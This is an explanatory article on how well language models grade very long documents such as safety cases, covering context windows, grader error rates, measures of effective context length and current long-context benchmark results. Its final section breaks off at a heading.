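# How reliably language models grade documents longer than they can use well

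## Tokens, context windows, graders and safety cases

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can assess a text, such as an essay or a software specification, against a list of criteria and return a score or a verdict. Engineers already use models this way on short items, such as single requirements in a specification. Some researchers now propose using them on safety cases, the documents in which the builders of railways, reactors or medical devices argue that a system is safe enough to operate. These can run to hundreds of pages. The leading models accept texts that long, but their accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, and readers can't easily tell from a fluent verdict whether the model made good use of the whole document.

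### Tokens and context windows

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Google's guide *Understand and count tokens*, the letter z and the word cat are single tokens, while long words break into several. Google equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Three quarters of a word per token, or 4/3 tokens per word, is a convenient figure within that range. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens and cuts a larger one into tiles of 258 tokens each, so diagrams can add many tokens to an engineering document.

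The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, meaning one request and the response to it. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, this limit covers the instructions, any attached documents, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and the answer.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a context window of 1 million tokens, of which its reasoning and answer can use up to 128,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and limits input to 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens according to AI Toolbox, a third-party site. This is consistent with Google Cloud's *Long context*, which gives 1 million as standard for Gemini. Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download and run, has a much smaller window of about 256,000 tokens,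 according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page.

The context window also depends on the product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for the older Claude Fable 5 in the chat application and 1 million in Claude Code, a programming tool. AI Toolbox reports that Google's Gemini app allows 32,000 tokens without a paid plan and 1 million on the Pro and Ultra plans.

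What happens at the limit also depends on how Claude is used. A program that sends Claude too long an input gets an error message. In the chat application, Claude can summarise earlier messages to make room for new ones, so a reviewer who pastes in a long report over several messages may get a verdict based on a summary of the opening chapters instead of their full text. The error is preferable because it makes clear that the report was not graded.

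None of these figures measures how well a model uses the text it accepts. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models and found that their performance became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. Newer models are far better at finding items in long texts. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to 1 million.

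A high retrieval score shows that a model can find a passage on request, which is the easier part of a review. A reviewer also has to notice relevant passages nobody asked about, spot missing material, and compare chapters with each other. A retrieval score is weak evidence that a model can do any of these. For this reason, a model's effective context length is defined as the longest input at which it still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. One model has many effective lengths, because the number changes with the task and the accuracy required.

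### Graders and their verdicts

A grader is a language model asked to score, compare, accept or reject texts. Researchers often call it an "LLM judge". Its instructions set out the criteria and the form of the verdict.

A grader can score one text, with a mark such as 7 out of 10 or an accept or reject, choose the better of two, or rank several from best to worst. Choosing is often easier than scoring because the grader needs no fixed idea of what a 7 means, but the better text may still be bad. Comparison also requires fitting more text in the context window. A 1-million-token window can hold two documents of 300,000 tokens each, but not four. Someone could rank ten such documents by comparing them two at a time, which takes 45 comparisons to cover every pair.

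Safety cases are most naturally graded one at a time, because a regulator usually has one case for one system and must accept or reject it, with reasons. Comparing two cases suits narrower jobs, such as checking whether a revised case improves on the previous version.

Testers evaluate a grader by comparing its verdicts with a reference judgement, which is the verdict of an expert or other trusted source on the same text. The catch rate is the share of errors that the grader reports, whether the errors were already in the text or planted by the testers. The false alarm rate is the share of sound passages that it faults. Testers can also calculate both rates for whole documents, using the share of flawed documents that the grader rejects and the share of sound documents that it rejects.

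Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose experts read 100 documents and find 10 flawed and 90 sound, and three graders then each judge the same 100.

| Grader | Flawed documents rejected | Sound documents rejected | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
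| Has some skill | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% | 89% |

The grader that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because its verdict doesn't depend on the document. Overall agreement, in the last column, can also mislead, because the grader that accepts everything scores slightly higher than the one with some skill, only because most of the documents are sound. Even the skilled grader is wrong in 9 of its 17 rejections, so somebody has to check them.

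A grader with a low error rate per page can still have a high error rate per document. If it wrongly faults 1% of sound pages, it will fault about five pages, on average, in a sound 500-page document. If one faulted page is enough to reject the document, and mistakes on different pages are independent, the chance that a sound 500-page document passes is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

### What a safety case contains

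*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry adopted the approach in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The idea was that a regulator should set the goal and the developer, who knows the system best, should show how the system meets it. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Researchers have recently begun to draft safety cases for advanced AI models.

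The argument is a hierarchy of claims in which lower claims support higher ones, and the lowest rest on evidence such as test results or simulations. In an invented example, a control centre wants to install software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

- Top claim: the warning software is acceptably safe for use at this control centre.
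  - Sub-claim A: the software warns of dangerous approaches at least two minutes ahead. Evidence: a report on tests with recordings of 10,000 past encounters between aircraft.
  - Sub-claim B: controllers act on the warnings in time. Evidence: a simulator trial with 24 controllers.
- Defeater, aimed at sub-claim A: the recordings are older than the helicopter base that now operates nearby, and they contain only airliners, which turn less sharply than helicopters.

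A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. The one above casts doubt on the step, so engineers call it an undercutting defeater. The test report may be accurate, and the software may even cope well with helicopters, but the tests are no longer good evidence that it does. A control centre log of a helicopter conflict that the software missed would be a rebuttal, because it would count directly against sub-claim A. In either case, the top claim lacks support until the developer deals with the problem, for example by repeating the tests with helicopter traffic.

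According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic review, some engineers write such arguments in prose, and many draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used kind of diagram. It shows claims as rectangles, the reasoning that links them as parallelograms, and evidence as circles. An extension of the notation covers defeaters of both kinds. The paper uses the broader term "assurance case", which also includes arguments about a system's security or reliability.

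The helicopter defeater is easy to understand once someone has written it down, but harder to find. The date of the recordings would be in the test report, perhaps in an appendix, and the helicopter base would be in a description of the local airspace somewhere in the case. Both passages are true, and neither looks suspicious alone.

People also struggle with this kind of reading. The developer first reviews its own safety case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Yu and colleagues, drawing on work by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, describe reviewers who have to find the argument in a very long document about a system they know less well than its developers do. Some check the presentation instead of the reasoning. Habli and colleagues add that a safety case can become a bureaucratic paper exercise, a danger exposed by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air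 Force Nimrod aircraft. A grader that rewarded tidy structure would pass such a case.

### A 500-page case in tokens

Real cases are much larger than the invented one. Yu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Maksimov and co-authors for the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The length in tokens depends on assumptions. At 500 words a page and 4/3 tokens a word, with an average of 40 pages for each cited document, the sums are:

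- the case: 500 pages × 500 words × 4/3 = about 333,000 tokens
- its evidence: 400 documents × 40 pages × 500 words × 4/3 = about 10.7 million tokens

The estimate of tokens per page is reasonable. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, or 667 tokens a page, which matches 500 words at 4/3 tokens each. Anthropic's help page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, which would reduce the case to 200,000 tokens and the evidence to 6.4 million. The 40 pages per document is a guess, and a real set of evidence would mix short certificates with very long test reports.

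The case therefore fits in a 1-million-token window with about two thirds of the space to spare, though at 333,000 tokens it is too long for Gemma 4. The evidence would fill more than ten 1-million-token windows, even without room for instructions or an answer. The case and all its evidence would fit into one call only if the cited documents averaged no more than about two and a half pages. Anthropic also limits a request to 600 PDF pages, which is just enough for the 500-page case but far too few for the 16,000 pages of evidence. Cost is a smaller obstacle. At the $8 per million input tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.2, processing the case once costs under $3 and processing the evidence once costs about $85, excluding output.

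So a grader that receives only the case can check whether the argument is coherent as written, but it has to rely on the case's description of the evidence. In the helicopter example, it would have the description of the airspace but not the appendix with the date of the recordings. The test report would fit in the same call, but someone would first have to suspect that this report, out of nearly 400 documents, was the one that mattered.

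If the right report is there, whether to trust the verdict depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the model can find and combine what is in the text, in this case a date in one document and a helicopter base in another. The second is whether it can judge what it has found. It would have to see that the missing helicopters undermine sub-claim A, and that another gap, such as a lack of recordings from one quiet weekend, probably does not. A model might do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. The third question is how anyone would know whether the verdict is right. A regulator with an "accept" on a 500-page case and no time to reread it needs to know how often the grader's verdicts are right on documents of that length, and a good record on five-page documents may not carry over.

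## How effective context length is measured

To measure an effective context length, testers give a model the same kind of task at several input lengths and record its score at each. They also choose a bar, which is the lowest score they would accept. If s(L) is the score at length L and b is the bar, then:

effective length = the largest tested L for which s(L) ≥ b

### Fixed and relative bars

Early tests of long inputs hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and asked the model to retrieve it. By 2024 many models did this almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Nvidia, made the needle tests harder and added other tasks. In some of its 13 tasks, a model has to collect every value attached to one keyword, follow a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2), pick out the most common words in a long list, or answer a question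 about one paragraph among many irrelevant ones. The researchers generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens (K is roughly a thousand), and averaged the scores.

The passing score in the study was 85.6%, which is what Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored on inputs of 4K tokens. A model therefore passes at 64K if it does as well there as Llama2-7B did on about six pages. All 17 models in the study had advertised context windows of 32K or more, but only ten passed at 32K. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, which both accept 128K tokens, passed up to 64K. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model to pass at every tested length, with 94.4% at 128K.

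A passing score can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in effective length. GradientAI's version of Llama 3, with a claimed window of 1 million tokens, scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points too low to pass, so its effective length is 16K. A slightly higher score would have doubled it. With 6,500 examples at each length, the standard error of a score near 85% is up to about 0.4 points, so a miss that small could easily be chance.

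*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) changed both the task and the passing threshold. In most needle tests, the question shares words with the needle, so a model can find it by matching words. NoLiMa removes that overlap. For example, one needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house to the city it is in.

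NoLiMa defines a model's effective context length as the longest length at which it scores at least 85% of its base score, which comes from its best results on texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%, and its effective length was 8K tokens. At 32K it scored 69.7%. GPT-4.1, a later model that accepts about 1 million tokens, had an effective length of 16K.

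The two rules can disagree about the same results. Here is an invented model, with its score in percent at each length:

| Input length | 1K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 92 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 70 |

The effective length is 16K with RULER's fixed threshold of 85.6 and 64K with a relative threshold of 0.85 × 92 = 78.2.

A relative bar shows how much of its ability a model loses as the input grows, which helps separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the task. But it lets weak models pass with low scores. LWM, a small model with a claimed window of 1 million tokens, scored 82.3% on RULER at 4K and never met the fixed bar. A relative bar based on that 4K score is 70.0%, and LWM passes it up to 16K. A fixed bar makes more sense for choosing a grader, because a model can keep 85% of a poor score and still grade poorly. The bar should be based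 on the job, though, because Llama2-7B's score on short inputs has no bearing on how accurate a safety reviewer needs to be.

### Averaging the whole curve

An effective length also hides the shape of the curve. With the relative bar, the invented model above would get 64K whether it scored 70 or 10 at 128K. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a benchmark published in May 2026 by the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University, drop the bar and average the curve instead. They test at 8K, 16K and so on, doubling up to 1M, and compute the area under the curve divided by its width:

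A = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ to ℓₙ are the tested lengths and sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. For the invented model between 8K and 128K, the steps are:

- 8K to 16K: 8 × 89 = 712
- 16K to 32K: 16 × 86 = 1,376
- 32K to 64K: 32 × 82 = 2,624
- 64K to 128K: 64 × 75 = 4,800

Dividing the sum of 9,512 by the width of 120 gives an average of 79.3. If the model then scored 60 at 256K, 50 at 512K and 40 at 1M, its average over the full range would be 54.1.

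The longest inputs dominate the average because the steps between input lengths double in size. Over the full range, the step from 512K to 1M tokens has half the weight, and everything below 64K has less than 6%. For a safety case of about 333,000 tokens, the scores at 256K and 512K would be more useful than the average.

ATLAS combines three groups of tests. Three basic skills (retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning) form one group, and four applications (question answering, learning from examples, code and memory) form another. In both groups the researchers average the curves. The last group consists of questions about realistic documents, which they test only at the documents' original lengths. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the group scores B, C and S:

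overall score = 3 ÷ (1/B + 1/C + 1/S)

When a model's scores vary between groups, their harmonic mean is lower than their ordinary average. A model with group scores of 80, 80 and 40 gets a harmonic mean of 60, compared with an ordinary average of 66.7.

Huang and colleagues tested 26 models and compared each model's overall score for context lengths of 8K to 128K with its score for 8K to 1M. The mean relative drop was 24.3%, and drops ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 running without step-by-step reasoning. The overall drops are smaller because they include the document questions, which have the same score in both ranges. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, dropped 33% on basic skills and 35% on applications, but 26% overall.

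The drop also varies between skills. GPT-5.2's average retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 when the range widened. The wider average still includes the shorter inputs, so retrieval beyond 128K was worse than 47.3, at about 42 by the area formula. But GPT-5.2 averaged 98.0 over the full range on learning from examples, where a model reads a long list of labelled examples and then labels a new one.

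Newer models kept more of their score than older ones in the same family. The drops below are calculated from the overall scores that Huang and colleagues report.

| Older and newer model | Older model's drop | Newer model's drop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 25.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 26.8% | 21.7% |
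| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The ATLAS results don't include more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Retrieval, at least, has continued to improve. GPT-6 Astra gets almost everything right on OpenAI's eight-needle test, which ATLAS uses to measure retrieval, even with the longest inputs. The scoring may differ in detail, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is too large for that to explain.

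### What can spoil a measurement

Tests usually lengthen an input by padding it with irrelevant text. The question and the answer stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the padding. The kind of padding matters as well as the amount. According to *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, a needle (the information a model must find) is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the surrounding text. A sentence about a magic number, for example, stands out in a collection of essays. Padding that resembles the needle makes it harder to retrieve. When Modarressi and colleagues added a single distractor sentence to their texts, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8K to 1K tokens.

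A long safety case is probably closer to the harder kind of text, because it may make similar claims about many subsystems. It also has more claims to check than a short one. Padding experiments can isolate the effect of length because they hold the amount of work constant, but they can't show how well a model performs when the work grows with the length.

A different problem arises when testers want a score at a length beyond a model's window, because they have to truncate the text. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle. If the answer was there, the model will probably fail however well it uses the rest, so the score mostly reflects the size of its window. They acknowledge that results beyond 128K mix real weakness with this overflow, and cite GLM-4.7, which fell from an overall score of 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so it too would have received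 shortened texts at 512K and 1M. This may explain part of the contrast in its results, since cutting the middle probably removes some of the needles from a haystack but leaves a long list of labelled examples still useful.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models, so "100K tokens" can mean more text for one model than for another. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids this by setting lengths in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million, so that every model gets the same text. The drawback is that context windows are measured in tokens, and a text of 1 million characters is 250,000 tokens at four characters per token but about 286,000 at three and a half.

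Finally, testers sometimes use different tasks at different lengths, so a drop in score may come from the change of task rather than the added length. This is a minor problem in ATLAS, whose code test starts at 32K and so isn't included in the application scores at 8K and 16K. It is a much more serious problem in a January 2026 study of one small model.

### A reported cliff in Qwen2.5-7B

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, used every text at its natural length to avoid padding or truncating it. They gave 1,000 reading questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a context window of 128K tokens. They scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. F1 stayed around 0.56 for texts that filled up to 40% of the window, then fell to 0.30 at 50%. They put the threshold for this drop at 43.2% of the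 window, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

The 500 short texts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the 500 long texts come from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. A question about one paragraph usually has its answer in a single sentence, while a question about a novel may depend on events in several chapters. So the short and long tests differ in the kind of question asked as well as in length.

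The change of dataset can't explain the sharp drop in performance on its own, because the drop falls within the 20% to 95% of the window that the NarrativeQA texts cover. But the texts at 40% and 50% are different stories with different questions. If many of the shorter texts were film scripts and most of the longer ones were novels, a difference in genre could be mistaken for an effect of length. Padding, despite its faults, keeps the question the same as the length changes.

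The reported lengths are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say the SQuAD texts average 1K tokens, but they also place them at 5% to 10% of the window, which would be at least 6,500 tokens. In an appendix, they put the same average at less than 1% of the window. They report that the NarrativeQA texts averaged 85K tokens before they removed the longest ones and 95K afterwards, but removing the longest texts can only lower the average. They also counted tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, tiktoken, instead of Qwen's own.

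The way Wang and colleagues searched for the threshold raises further doubts. They used five methods and treat the agreement among them as strong confirmation. But they searched only between 30% and 60% of the window with four of the methods, and between 35% and 55% with the fifth, so any thresholds they found had to be fairly close together. Before searching, they also discarded every answer with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring gives a 1 to any response that contains the reference answer, so this step removed the clearest successes along with the complete failures. A threshold found in the remaining answers is therefore weak evidence of how often the model answers correctly.

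A better check is to keep the same task and vary the length. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which is mainly about a way to improve performance on long inputs, includes scores for the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task called QA-1:

| Task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
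| NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | not tested |

QA-1 shows no cliff. Accuracy at 64K, which is past the supposed threshold, is only 7% lower in relative terms than at 32K. On NoLiMa, the model loses more than half its score between 4K and 32K, well below the threshold. The tasks and scoring differ from Wang and colleagues', so these results don't prove that the cliff is an artefact, but they make it hard to believe that Qwen2.5-7B has one critical length for all tasks. The 40% rule is not safe to apply to other tasks or models.

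### One model, many effective lengths

Qwen2.5-7B has a different effective length for each combination of task and threshold, even though the scores are the same. The relative threshold in this table is 85% of the model's score at 4K, the shortest length tested.

| Task | Effective length with a fixed bar of 85.6 | Effective length with the relative bar |
|---|---|---|
| QA-1 | 4K | 32K |
| NoLiMa | none | 8K |

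Larger models show the same pattern. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64K on RULER and 2K on NoLiMa. The gap comes from the tasks rather than the thresholds, because the model's effective length on RULER would still be 64K if the threshold were 85% of its own score at 4K.

ATLAS gives more evidence that scores on one skill poorly predict scores on another. Across the 26 models, retrieval scores for inputs up to 128K had almost no correlation with scores on code (0.07, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). When the range widened to 1M, GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its question-answering score, but its score on learning from examples did not fall, so testing only that skill would not have revealed the decline.

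A model's effective length therefore depends on the task and on the score counted as passing, so "this model is good up to 200,000 tokens" is incomplete without both. None of these benchmarks measures how well models grade documents.

An effective length measured on retrieval tasks is at best a rough upper limit for grading, because a grader also has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. To find an effective length for grading, testers would have to run the grading task itself at several lengths and require both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

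## What long-context benchmarks test and how current models score

The leading models can now find almost any single passage in a text of several hundred thousand tokens. They make more mistakes when following a chain of links through the text, and they often fail to work out the final state of something after thousands of small changes, though a document reviewer needs to do all three.

The scores below are for slightly older models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (both September 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), because benchmark results lag behind releases. The newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may do better.

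### How much information, and how scattered

Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, sort long-text tasks by two properties besides length. Scope is the smallest amount of information that is enough to answer. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find. It rises when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates the pieces, or when the information appears in only a few places. They illustrate this with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City:

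| Question | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | small | low |
| Was the mayor elected before or after Hurricane Sandy hit the city? | two passages | higher |
| How many syllables are in the article? | the whole text | low |
| What makes the city prominent on the world stage? | large | high |

Most benchmarks in Goldman and colleagues' 2024 survey were demanding on at most one of two properties, how much of the input a task needs and how dispersed the needed information is. The tests that needed the whole input, such as finding the most common words in a list, were artificial and had low dispersion. Goldman and colleagues give no formula for measuring either property and acknowledge that their placement of benchmarks is partly subjective. Reviewing a safety case is demanding on both, because the reviewer needs much of the text and the passages that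 bear on one claim may be hundreds of pages apart.

Neither property covers the work left after the model finds the information, and current models do worst on this work. For example, an account's balance after 5,000 transactions depends on every line. The lines are easy to find, but the model has to process all of them without a mistake.

### Finding one passage

Needle-in-a-haystack tests date from 2023. A typical test places a needle, such as "One of the special magic numbers for golden is: 3017169", among unrelated essays and asks the model for the golden number. The model needs only a little information (small scope), and all of it is in one place (low dispersion). Mai and Attia report in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard, that some early long-context models failed even this test.

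Today's models rarely fail recall tests. *LEAPS*, a benchmark that Yen, Mani and colleagues at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street published in October 2026, includes a recall test for comparison. The test combines needle tasks from RULER with a lookup task from HELMET, a 2025 collection of long-context tests. In the lookup task, the model has to find the value that belongs to one key in a long list. The five commercial models tested scored close to the maximum with inputs of 512K tokens, and the better open models scored above 90% at 128K.

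MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, adds distractors. Mai and Attia describe a typical item, a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many short texts, including several identical requests for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to return the second tapir poem with a random code in front. A response without the code scores zero. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the response matches the right poem, so the wrong tapir poem can still earn some points. The model still needs to find only one passage, but it has to distinguish that passage from similar ones and track their order.

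GPT-6 Astra also gets almost everything right on this test, even in the version with eight identical requests, called the eight-needle test. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256K to 512K tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512K to 1M, according to OpenAI. These scores are the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. OpenAI's comparison has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

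### Following links and counting

OpenAI's GraphWalks tests whether a model can use one piece of information to find the next. The input is a long list of links between points with meaningless names. Suppose the links are a→b, a→c, b→d, c→e and e→f. In one kind of question, the model must find a point's parents, the points that link directly to it. The only parent of d is b. In the other kind, the model must do a breadth-first search (BFS), such as finding every point exactly two steps from a. The answer is d and e, which the model can't find without first finding b and c. Answers are scored by F1, which falls when the model leaves out correct points or includes wrong ones.

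Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parent questions and 79.4 on BFS questions with 1M-token inputs, according to Agentpedia, a third-party site that draws on Anthropic's system card for the model. With 256K-token inputs, it scored 91.1 on BFS questions. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, scored 85.9 on BFS questions at 256K and 68.1 at 1M. Another third-party site, jc-aiwiki, gives the same BFS scores at 1M and reports that Mythos 5 ran at maximum reasoning effort, with scores averaged over five trials. The results are also a guide to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as another configuration of the same model.

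Yen and colleagues count GraphWalks as a recall test because every link is in the text. But a model that misses b in the example also misses d, and the 18-point gap between the two kinds of question at 1M tokens suggests that following links adds difficulty beyond recall.

The same researchers ran all three tests on two open models, and the results show how the tests differ. Their version of MRCR has four identical requests instead of eight.

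| Model | Test | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MRCR | 91.1 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | GraphWalks | 75.1 | 76.7 | 42.7 |
| Kimi Linear | Recall | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Kimi Linear | MRCR | 94.3 | 91.8 | 81.5 |
| Kimi Linear | GraphWalks | 68.5 | 61.2 | 55.1 |

Anyone who tested only recall would conclude that both models handle 128K tokens perfectly well.

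The GraphWalks scores at 128K may overstate how well models do. Four versions of Qwen3, another open model, all scored 29.0 at that length, although they scored 0.0 on recall. They had probably run out of room in the context window and produced no usable answer. The 29.0 likely comes from questions that have no matching points, where a blank counts as correct. If so, Gemma 4's 42.7 is only about 14 points better than giving no answer.

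Aggregation tasks require a model to use more of the text. In Oolong, a benchmark published by Bertsch and colleagues in November 2025, the model has to classify many small pieces of text and then combine the results. To take an invented example, a model might be given 3,000 customer messages and asked whether complaints outnumbered enquiries in March. Each message is easy to classify, but no single message contains the answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% with inputs of 128K tokens. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

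### Real documents and whole novels

Artificial tests are easy to lengthen and mark, but the relevant passages in real documents don't stand out as planted needles do. LongBench v2, which Bai and colleagues released in 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions about material such as reports, legal texts and code, with inputs from 8,000 to 2 million words. As an invented example, a question might give the model a company's annual report and its auditor's letter, and ask which of four explanations for rising costs both documents support. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, where guessing would give 25%. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, the five commercial models all scored near the top on recall, but their scores on the longest LongBench v2 items varied.

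AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 100 questions, each about a set of real documents that totals roughly 100,000 tokens. To answer, a model usually has to combine facts from several of the documents. Until recently, AA-LCR counted towards the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. The company's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, from September 2026, lists it among the index's nine tests, but the newer version of the index in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* leaves it out. Claude Fable 5.2's first place in the newer version is therefore no evidence of how it would do on AA-LCR.

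Novels are useful for testing long-context models because events in one chapter change the meaning of events in another, and many novels are longer than 128K tokens. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading models to summarise plots, describe the world of the story and say how much time passes in it. The last task is a good example of large scope and high dispersion, because a novelist may mark the passing of time with a date on one page and falling leaves on another. None of the models remained stable beyond 64K tokens. The study appeared in March 2026, so it does not cover models released since the summer.

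Famous novels also bring a risk that the model already knows the plot. ∞Bench, an earlier set of tests, replaced the names of main characters to reduce this risk, as Mai and Attia explain. The risk is lower for a new safety case, since its text won't have been in the training data.

### Keeping track of changes

In the tests so far, most of what the model has to report is written somewhere in the text. State tracking instead requires the model to compute the answer. LEAPS has six datasets for state tracking and six for what Yen and colleagues call pattern learning, which means predicting a new case from many past ones. They tested 30 models on inputs from 8K to 512K tokens, but tested only the five commercial models on the longest inputs.

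Three of the state-tracking tasks gave those models particular trouble at 512K:

- **Cups.** There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The input is a long list of instructions such as "On table 58, swap cups 2 and 4", and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up.
- **Coins.** Each of 100 tables has five piles of coins. The instructions add a coin, remove one or swap two piles, and the model has to give the final size of three piles.
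- **Orderbook.** Ten traders place and cancel orders to buy and sell. The model has to work out how many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price.

Each task has a naive baseline, which is the score of someone who has lost track and guesses. In Cups, a random guess places each ball correctly one time in five. In Coins, the guess is that the piles haven't changed since the start, and in Orderbook it is the quantity and price given in the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did no better than these guesses, and sometimes did worse. Each model answered only 50 items per task, so a score near 20% could be off by up to 11 points either way. That makes comparisons with the baseline uncertain, but a model that could do the task would score near 100%.

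Some scores are worse than they look. A Coins score of 60%, for example, corresponds to an average error of 40 coins on a scale from 0 to 100. Four open models that the researchers examined more closely scored about 60% at 128K tokens, below the baseline.

Models score better on shorter inputs. The next table shows average results on the state-tracking tasks, in standard deviations above or below the mean across all models and lengths up to 128K.

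| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The three commercial models score almost the same at the shortest lengths and diverge as length increases. At 128K tokens, all three still score clearly above chance, but Gemma 4 does not, despite its near-perfect recall.

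The models failed partly because of how they approached the task. In Cups, only about one instruction in a hundred concerns the table in question, so a person would copy out those lines and ignore the rest. One Qwen 3.5 model instead worked through the instructions for every table and ran out of tokens around instruction 817. When open reasoning models had between 8K and 32K tokens to think, their scores sometimes rose up to 16K and then levelled off. The commercial models ran at medium reasoning effort, so they might score better at a higher setting.

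Pattern learning matters when a grader is shown many past verdicts as examples. In one LEAPS dataset, the model sees how a fictional conference chair ranked earlier papers and must rank new ones by the same hidden preferences. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most did worse as the input grew further, even though more examples should make the task easier. On a different dataset, GPT-OSS-120B checked two examples, concluded that the answer was always the last number in the row, and ignored the rest of the input.

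### Four levels of difficulty

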